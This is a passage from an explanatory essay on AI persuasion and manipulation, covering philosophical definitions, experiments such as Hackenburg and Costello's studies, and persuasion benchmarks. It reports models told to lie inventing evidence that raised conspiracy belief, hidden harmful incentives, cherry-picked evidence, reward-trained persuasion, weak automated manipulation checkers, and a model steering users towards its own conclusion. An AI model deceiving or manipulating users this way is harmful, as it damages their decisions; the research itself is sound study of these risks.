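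A change in belief can be predictable without being suspect. A geography teacher can expect a lesson to move a pupil who believes in a flat Earth, because the teacher knows something the pupil doesn't. Similarly, someone who knew the defendant was innocent would expect the judge's belief in guilt to fall, on average, from 30% to about 21%, and someone who knew the defendant was guilty would expect it to rise to 50%. Those predictions depend on the facts of the case. If a whole population starts out mistaken, fair evidence will also move most of it the same way.

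The warning sign of manipulation is that an outsider could predict from the speaker's aim alone how listeners' beliefs will change. A researcher could test for this by assigning an assistant to argue for some true claims and some false ones. Good evidence should raise belief in the true claims and lower it in the false ones. If belief in both rises by about the same amount, the assistant is persuading people by means that work equally well for falsehoods.

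### Three accounts of manipulation

The six true statements misled the user. Whether the assistant also manipulated the user depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of their definitions into three rough groups, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, influence by trickery, or influence by pressure.

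The clearest example of bypassing reason would be a subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such adverts worked. By that standard, presenting the six studies is not manipulation, because the user thinks about them carefully. But the standard also excludes guilt trips and most other everyday cases of manipulation. Some philosophers therefore broaden it to cover any influence that isn't rational. That is too broad, because it includes dressing up for a job interview, which gives the employer little evidence of how the candidate usually looks.

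Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a definition in between. They write that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the six studies quite well, because the user sees the studies but not how they were chosen. It also explains why the same six would be unobjectionable in reply to "give me the best case for white paint", since the user would then know about the selection. It is harder to decide whether a user could "easily" become aware of the influence. The other four studies may be one search away, but a user who doesn't know they exist has no reason to search. As a general definition, hidden influence also doesn't easily account for nagging and peer pressure, which people notice and still call manipulative.

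Trickery accounts of manipulation extend the idea of deception. On these accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. Iago's treatment of Othello is a standard example. Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Her description doesn't quite fit the roof-paint example, where each study is a good reason, but the six together lead the user to believe that they fairly represent the research. Even if the paint works, the user may be far too sure that it does.

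Defenders of trickery accounts disagree about how to judge whether a state of mind is faulty. Some go by the influencer's own view, so an assistant whose search returned only the six favourable studies would be passing on an honest mistake. Others ask whether the belief is in fact faulty, so the user's overconfidence would count as faulty whatever the assistant had found.

Pressure accounts cover influence that makes refusing worse for the person without going as far as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug, despite being unconvinced by the case for it, because the doctor will be upset otherwise. An assistant that lists six studies once doesn't apply this kind of pressure. It would if it listed them again each time the user hesitated and added that sensible homeowners had already bought the paint. Trickery and pressure have so little in common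 that several philosophers define manipulation as influence by either one. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain why a single word should apply to both.

Moti Gorin's definition of manipulation may fit selective disclosure best. Gorin defines it as a process of influence "that deliberately fails to track reasons", and allows that the person being influenced may reason perfectly well throughout. An assistant fits that description if it picks studies because their results favor what a shop sells, and would have picked other studies if the shop sold a different product.

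Every answer has to leave something out, but a developer can't use that to excuse an assistant that leaves out whatever is inconvenient. Noggle makes a similar argument about nudges, which are small changes to how people meet a choice, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. He is answering the defence that such influence is unavoidable. In his example, Jones is on his way to a job interview on a crowded underground train, where he is bound to bump into people. He spots a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival on purpose.

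Gorin's word "deliberately" raises a different problem, because an assistant might omit evidence without anyone at the company intending it. It might learn in training that users give higher ratings to answers without unwelcome studies, and start leaving them out. Noggle considers an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. One could say either that such a system can't manipulate because it has no intentions, or that manipulation doesn't require intentions. Michael Klenk avoids this choice by defining manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. That definition suits a system built to maximise sales or ratings, since its designers can be careful or careless about whether it shows people reasons.

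### Sorting AI influence by mechanism

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, wanted definitions that developers could use. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* divides persuasion by AI into two kinds. Rationally persuasive outputs are likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs are likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases or mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. Neither definition mentions intention, so both can apply to an assistant without anyone having to decide whether it has intentions.

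El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. If an assistant uses sound arguments to convince someone to eat more healthily, and that person goes on to develop an eating disorder, the outcome is harmful although the process was fair. Manipulation harms people in the process itself, because it interferes with how they decide, even if the decision turns out well. The researchers focus on process because outcomes depend heavily on circumstances. Advice to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight.

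They then group the ways a model can persuade into six mechanisms and rank them by the risk of process harm. Deception and openly manipulative strategies, such as threats and gaslighting (making people doubt their sense of reality), carry the highest risk. Building rapport, seeming human and altering the choice environment rank in the middle. Personalisation carries the least risk, since fitting an argument to a person's interests can be part of reasoning with them.

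The six studies show how hard it is to keep the two definitions apart. Each study is relevant, so the answer looks like rational persuasion, but together they misrepresent the research. El-Sayed and colleagues list this as "cherry-picking" under the choice environment, which puts it in the middle of their ranking. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to distinguish in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good research on exercise while also shaming a client about their body.

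Cherry-picking by an assistant may deserve more than a middling risk rating, because it is much harder to detect than the mechanisms ranked above it. One proposed remedy is to have a language model read outputs and flag manipulation. That model can find a threat or an insult in the text, but an answer that cites six favourable studies reads the same whether the assistant left out four opposing ones or none existed. To catch the omission, the checker would need access to the research as well as the conversation.

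The legal prohibition is narrower. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It probably would not prohibit overselling a tin of roof paint.

### Two objections to fair argument

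In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), George Tsai argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their ability to find or weigh the evidence, and when it gets in the way of their working the matter out for themselves. This challenges the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that sharing good reasons is the innocent alternative to manipulation. A user who asks an assistant when the local homeopath opens, and gets the opening hours followed by six paragraphs on failed trials, might well find the response paternalistic. Even if every paragraph were accurate and balanced, the user could fairly ask why the assistant assumed they had never heard the arguments.

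Noggle describes a related case, in which someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has the right to decide and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. Noggle doesn't think this is manipulation, but it is still too much influence. Offering even a faultless argument can be disrespectful because of its timing or the speaker's persistence.

Keeping quiet can also be disrespectful. An assistant that withholds evidence because it might upset the user has also judged what the user can handle. Marcia Baron, whose work Noggle discusses, treats manipulativeness as one extreme and failing to offer helpful advice as the other, as when a host doesn't try to stop a drunk guest from driving home. A user who asks whether homeopathy works is asking for the evidence. For the user who asked about opening hours, a single sentence offering to go through the evidence would be enough,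 unless they mention that they plan to give up their insulin. Tsai's objection is a good reason for an assistant to be careful about when and how often it argues, but it doesn't show that users are better off without the evidence.

Robin McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?* focuses more on society than on any one conversation. McKenna thinks some fears about persuasive AI may be overblown. The central worry is that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on to discuss moral and political questions. This could happen even if every argument were fair. Suppose a million people ask the same assistant about a housing policy, and it gives each of them the same honest summary, focused on rents and building costs. Nobody has deceived them, but an argument about what the policy would do to a neighbourhood's character may drop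 out of public discussion because the summary had no room for it. Readers of a thousand local newspapers can fill in the gaps for one another because each paper overlooks something different, but the users of a single assistant can't, because they all have the same gap.

One reply is that a few broadcasters and search engines already had this sort of influence, and that assistants at least let people ask for the other side. Assistants also make it easier for a tenants' group with no press office to put its case well. Competition between companies could also help if their assistants differ and people consult more than one. But users can ask for an argument only if they suspect it exists, which is the same difficulty they had with the four missing studies. A reviewer who checked each conversation for fairness would find nothing wrong. To see whether arguments were disappearing, the reviewer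 would have to compare what an assistant tells many people with what they might have heard elsewhere.

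## Experiments in which AI is told to change people's minds

Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments to measure how far a conversation with an AI can shift people's opinions. In every case, they choose a conclusion before the conversation starts and instruct a model to argue for it. Some instructions require the model to tell the truth, and others allow it to lie.

### What makes a model persuasive

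*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these projects, in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations could last two to ten rounds of messages and averaged seven rounds and nine minutes. The list of issues balanced left-wing and right-wing positions, and the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies.

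A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers' views by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people's views by 3.6 points more. When the researchers followed up with some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, remained.

Persuasive power rose less steeply with model size than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in training would add an estimated 1.6 points to the 10.6 that the leading models of the time already achieved. But two releases of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The two releases differed in their post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned to predict text. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways,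 size was not reliably related to persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They first had two open models from Meta's Llama family imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. This added 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. They then trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn the assistant drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3, according to the version published in *Science*. The smaller Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points. Like RLHF, the method uses a reward model, but this one scores expected belief change instead of approval.

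Personalisation added surprisingly little, on average 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and others were trained on details such as age and party, but no form of personalisation added more than one point.

Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences) both did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all conditions, and 75%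 among the commercial models. These are correlations, because the experiment varied prompts and training but did not directly control the number of claims.

### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but accuracy fell in the conditions where persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 78% of the time under other prompts and 62% when the prompt told it to concentrate on facts. It was about 12.5 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive GPT-4o. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

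The researchers estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

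The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, and its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. One plausible explanation is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs short of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones. The models that imitated successful conversations were an encouraging exception. They became 4.9 points more accurate without becoming less persuasive, so a developer may be able to improve either accuracy or persuasiveness without reducing the other.

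### Three elections

Opinions about policy may be easier to change than loyalty to a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change people's views of candidates during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

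Americans who had talked with the model supporting Kamala Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who had talked with the model supporting Donald Trump. The corresponding gap for Trump was 2.2 points. The gaps were larger in Canada (8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki). Each gap compares two models supporting opposing candidates, so it overstates the effect of one model alone. The model supporting Carney raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 5.0 points from before the conversation to after it. All these figures are based on voting intentions stated in a survey, and some people may have voted differently.

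Lin and colleagues point out that the effects on candidate preference were still larger than researchers typically find for video adverts. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

Lin and colleagues also told some models to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, this cut the gain in intended votes for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. It made no clear difference to intended votes for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. On this measure, the evidence that facts are what persuade people is less consistent than in the British experiments.

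Models told to be truthful were still more accurate when arguing for one side than for the other. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that political persuasion by AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". The likely cause is an imbalance in the models' knowledge, so a campaign could benefit from this imbalance without asking the models to lie.

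### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

None of this shows whether a capable person would have done better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI with expert humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and for the political issues all of them used the facts-and-evidence strategy from the 2025 work.

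To find good opponents, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours at the researchers' expense, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

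| Persuader | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one study. The same debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points on that comparison before coaching. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

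For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

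Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the models to about the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell further than their ratings of its warmth.

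The number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well across people and machines, but it can't fully explain it. Coaching increased the number of claims in the debaters' conversations by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Something about the debaters' claims, or about what they said around them, made up for the smaller number.

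In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control conversation. The canvassers increased it by 7 pence, although their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

These effects faded. Between five and ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were volunteers in online surveys talking to strangers, so the result may not extend to persuaders people already know and trust.

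### Whether more information amounts to evidence-sharing

The psychologist Tom Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, read the two 2025 studies as good news for human rationality. He writes that language models are "not a kind of magical persuasive sauce". They cite evidence and make arguments, as people do, and backing up a claim turned out to matter more than psychological tricks for getting round someone's judgement. He compares the alarm to a panic about books, which can also be full of lies and have been for thousands of years. If models start to spread falsehoods, he expects people to stop trusting them and the models to lose their persuasive power as a result.

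Stafford also thought that models had shown nothing like superhuman persuasion. The 2026 experiments have made that claim out of date, at least for text, but his main point still holds because it is about how models persuade people rather than how much.

Listeners can't check claims as fast as they hear them. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in the 2026 study, is one every 23 seconds. If looking up each claim took two minutes, checking them all would take about an hour and a quarter. Listeners can check a few claims or rely on their general impression, but their impressions were almost useless for judging accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether the other party had "lied or made things up", the answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Listeners who heard more false claims also tended to say they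 had learned more, and the link was just as strong as it was for true claims.

This is also a problem for Stafford's hope that unreliable models will lose people's trust, because people first have to notice that the models are unreliable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot made users less wary, even when its information was badly wrong. Giving users a way to verify the answers restored some of their scepticism. Over years, journalists and fact-checkers might assess models as reviewers assess books, but they can't see most conversations with an assistant, whereas a reviewer can read the same book as everyone else.

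It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little, as it should if it is relevant and new. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, which is also a good reason to change one's mind. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations. The length of a model's list is almost no evidence of which side is right, because the model can list 37 facts for whichever side the researchers assign. A person who lists 37 facts in favour of a policy, by contrast, has usually studied it, and may have come to favour it for that reason.

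Sharing evidence includes giving the reasons against one's own view, but these models were told to win. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle (2025) makes a related point about democracy: people can yield to the better argument only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. Thirty-seven true claims for one side would still be selective disclosure. An assistant that gave a user 20 facts on each side, in a clear order and with sources to check, would be sharing evidence even at that length, and its speed would help the user.

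The slowed AI had the same knowledge and aim as the fast one, but its effect was 4.2 points smaller when listeners had a minute and a half between short messages. Some of that drop presumably came from information that people never received, and some may have come from objections that they now had time to think of. An advocate of evidence-sharing would regret only the part due to missing information, but the experiment did not separate the two.

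### Whether truth has an advantage

A more direct test of whether people respond to good evidence is to have the same model argue for both true and false claims. The best-known study in this field, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), tested only arguments against conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it with evidence that addressed their particular reasons. Belief fell by about 20% of its starting level (from 80 to about 64, for example), and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs met emotional needs and would resist facts. David Rand gave MIT Sloan a simpler explanation for why they persist, that "it's hard to marshal just the right set of facts" for each believer.

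In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. They posted corrected data in September. The main analyses now include 2,044 participants, compared with the 2,190 given in the original abstract, and Costello and colleagues still report a reduction of about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that Costello's group has also shown that such conversations can counter conspiracy theories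 while they are still emerging.

People in these studies may have changed their minds because the evidence was good, or because a fluent and well-informed speaker wanted them to. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, designed to separate these explanations. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 on the usual scale. A model then argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. A later check found that 91% of the theories were false and 2% were true, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

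| Model | Change towards the theory when arguing for it (points) | Change away from it when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the models were allowed to lie, truth had no consistent advantage on average. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied some fabricated evidence, and by then the participant was writing about standing up to people in power. The safeguards on the standard GPT-4o hardly mattered, since it argued for the theory in 97% of conversations.

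True arguments produced large changes in belief more often than false ones did, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. False arguments made many people think the theory might have some truth to it, while true ones led a smaller number to give it up.

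The false beliefs were also easy to correct, at least straight away. Participants were told that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI that had read the whole conversation then rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. The participant who had reached 99% finished at 10%. This is reassuring about people's ability to recover, but outside a laboratory people rarely get an immediate rebuttal of every false claim they have just heard.

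People's willingness to endorse the theory in public did not change in the same way as their belief in it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by less than nine points with every model. People may be more careful about making a claim when their reputation depends on it.

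The experiments produced conflicting results on how people rated the AI. In the first two, participants rated the model higher for its arguments and for new information when it had argued for the conspiracy. The abstract repeats that finding, but in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, restricted to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, ratings were higher when it had argued against the conspiracy. It is too early to conclude that people prefer an AI that misleads them.

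### Telling the model to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues changed only the instructions. The model still had to persuade, but it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". When it argued for conspiracy theories, it now raised belief in them by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. When it argued against them, it lowered belief by about as much as before. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

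Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as it was told to. In these conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points, and the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it had begun to lay out accurate information. Where the model did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of the standard model's effect, or between seven and eight points. So an AI that was trying to say only true things could still move people a fair way towards theories that were nearly all false, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

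The instruction addresses fabrication but does little to prevent selective disclosure. It is easy to add and would help a company whose assistant makes things up through carelessness. It offers no protection against someone who wants to mislead people, because they can leave it out. The experiment was exploratory and compared groups that the researchers had recruited separately.

A developer can build a similar constraint into the model itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same permission to lie as Claude, Gemini and Grok, but it argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of conversations and against it in most of the others. When it was told to promote a theory, 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

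These experiments come close to applying the test for manipulation, which is whether an outsider could predict the change in belief from the speaker's aim alone. For the models that were free to lie and did so, an outsider could predict the direction of the change from the assigned side, and knowing the facts of the case added almost nothing. When the models were instructed to be accurate, the facts began to matter. With GPT-5.2, belief in the theories fell even when the researchers had asked the model to increase it.

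### Arguing back

Most of this research varies what the AI does. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments, conducted with S. Jung, that varied only whom participants believed they were talking with. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants they were talking with an AI and others that it was a person. In both cases, a language model wrote all the replies, following instructions to argue against the participant's initial opinion.

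People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many explained that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in its code. Arguing back seems a waste of effort if the other side will never change its position.

Under Mercier and Sperber's theory, it seems harmful for people to think there is no point in objecting to an AI, because they have then stopped looking for flaws in a one-sided argument. The belief is also a slightly odd mistake, since assistants often give in too easily when a user pushes back.

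By contrast, Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports a study in which belief in conspiracy theories and other questionable ideas fell just as much whether people took the AI for a machine or a person. The topics may explain the difference. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked has arguments ready and is likely to use them against anyone, whereas few people have much to say in defence of evening exercise. If that is right, whether people think they are talking to a machine or a person would matter most for everyday preferences they rarely defend, such as what to buy or where to go on holiday.

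### What an instruction to persuade leaves open

Researchers who tell a model to argue for a position learn what it can do, but not how often it would pick a side if a user simply asked a question. GPT-4o would argue on request that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals, but we can't infer from this whether it would ever bring the idea up itself. Some of the losses in accuracy appeared only when the prompt demanded an answer packed with facts for one side, so we can't assume they would also occur in response to ordinary questions.

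The usual control group hears nothing about the issue, so comparing against it can't separate the effect of advocacy from the effect of information. A balanced account of the same policy might also have moved people, and in some cases it should have. To find out how much of the AI's roughly 13 points in the contest with the debaters came from advocacy, researchers would need a third group that talked with an assistant told only to inform.

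AI could be less or more persuasive in ordinary use than in these experiments. Survey participants earn money for reading long political messages that most people would abandon. But participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they could discount what it told them. Someone who simply asks a question has less reason to do so.

The GPT-5.2 result is the best hint of how a model behaves when its training, rather than its instructions, determines which side it takes. GPT-5.2 was told to promote the conspiracy theory, but belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. The model moved people towards a conclusion that neither the researchers nor the participants had asked for. Since nearly all the theories were false, this made people's beliefs more accurate. On a question with no settled answer, the same disposition would mean the model was pursuing its own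 agenda, which an experiment can't detect if it tells the model what to argue.

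## Benchmarks that score models on persuasion and manipulation

Few developers can run an experiment on tens of thousands of people each time they finish a model. A benchmark is a standard test that scores every model on the same tasks. A persuasion benchmark also needs a listener, which can be a person or a second model, and using a model is far cheaper. Its designers must decide whether to score only how much the persuader changes the listener's mind or also how it does so.

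### Counting techniques separately from effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, measures both persuasion and manipulation. It defines manipulation as the subset of persuasion that works by bypassing a person's capacity to reason. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with topics from public policy, finance and health.

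Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model for at least five rounds or read a set of cards that favoured one side. In one version the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. In another it had the covert goal without those instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

The researchers measured the tested model's tendency to manipulate by having a language model search the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

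The effect on people was measured separately. The table shows the share of people who started on the opposite side and switched to the one the model or the cards supported.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Instructing the model to manipulate people made a clear difference to how many switched sides on health, but not on policy or finance. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while blaming an outside group was associated with more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that counting manipulative techniques is a poor way to predict how much people's beliefs will change.

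Stronger views and willingness to act also did not always go together. Indian participants were more willing than the others to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus over a policy, even though the conversations and cards strengthened their existing views less often.

The list of eight techniques leaves out cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues included in their earlier classification. A model that relied on cherry-picking could therefore be recorded as using none of the listed techniques. Participants might not notice the cherry-picking either. In the policy conversations, they rated a model arguing for one side between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 for offering "a balanced and objective perspective".

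The automatic judge correctly classified 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of mostly borderline ones. On a small sample of those, it agreed with experts slightly more often than chance, and lay raters agreed with the experts no more often than chance. Two benchmarks could easily report different rates of manipulation for the same model because they use different thresholds for what counts as manipulation.

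### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary use in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. In their test, called Puppet, 1,035 people in the US and UK picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. Most talked to a version with a hidden incentive. Harmful incentives included getting users to spend more, reveal personal data or depend on the chatbot. Prosocial ones included pointing users to cheaper options or support from other people.

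Participants rated a related statement before and after the conversation, such as "Investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial" for the question about investing. Success meant that the rating moved in the direction of the hidden incentive. Beliefs moved by an average of 5.8 points with an incentive and 1.4 without one. Harmful incentives accounted for the difference, moving beliefs by about 10 points, while prosocial ones had no clear effect. Giving the model the participant's personal details and personality scores made no clear difference.

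Shen and colleagues suggest that the prosocial versions often pushed people towards views they already held, which left little room for movement. The results therefore do not show that bad advice is naturally more persuasive than good advice.

Puppet distinguishes good aims from bad ones, but not whether the model pursues them by fair means. Even a prosocial incentive is hidden from the user, and a model can pursue a harmful one using accurate facts. Some of the statements are also hard to call harmful, such as the claim that AI tools in education can be beneficial for learning, which a user might come to believe for good reasons.

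The researchers also rated the conversations with four existing automatic measures of manipulation or persuasion. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. A quiet recommendation with no obvious warning signs can change someone's beliefs a lot, and text full of pressure can fail to change anyone's.

### One model persuading another

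Cheng and You's benchmark, which builds on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory of Bayesian persuasion, tests how well one language model can persuade another. The persuader argues for one of 475 claims taken from debate sites and earlier research. The listener, usually a small Llama model, states its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, and the score is the number of points its position moves. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the seven persuaders tested, with an average gain of 0.23 points after one round and 1.27 after three.

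Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to make a weaker model more persuasive. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote messages to the listener and was rewarded according to how far the listener moved. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to the 0.44 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training. In a single round, its gain was still almost zero. The training also helped with two listeners the model had never practised on, so it had learned more than how to persuade one particular listener.

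In the theory, the speaker can't misreport the evidence. The reward didn't check for accuracy, so an invented statistic that moved the listener would have earned as much as a real one. Steady gains across hundreds of claims may also mean that the listener, unlike the judge in the theory, took one-sided arguments at face value.

The 45 people who took part in the research only read transcripts and judged whether the listener's reactions were reasonable. Nobody has reported whether the small model in this research became better at persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, tested their persuasion training on the public.

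### A game that rewards leaving things out

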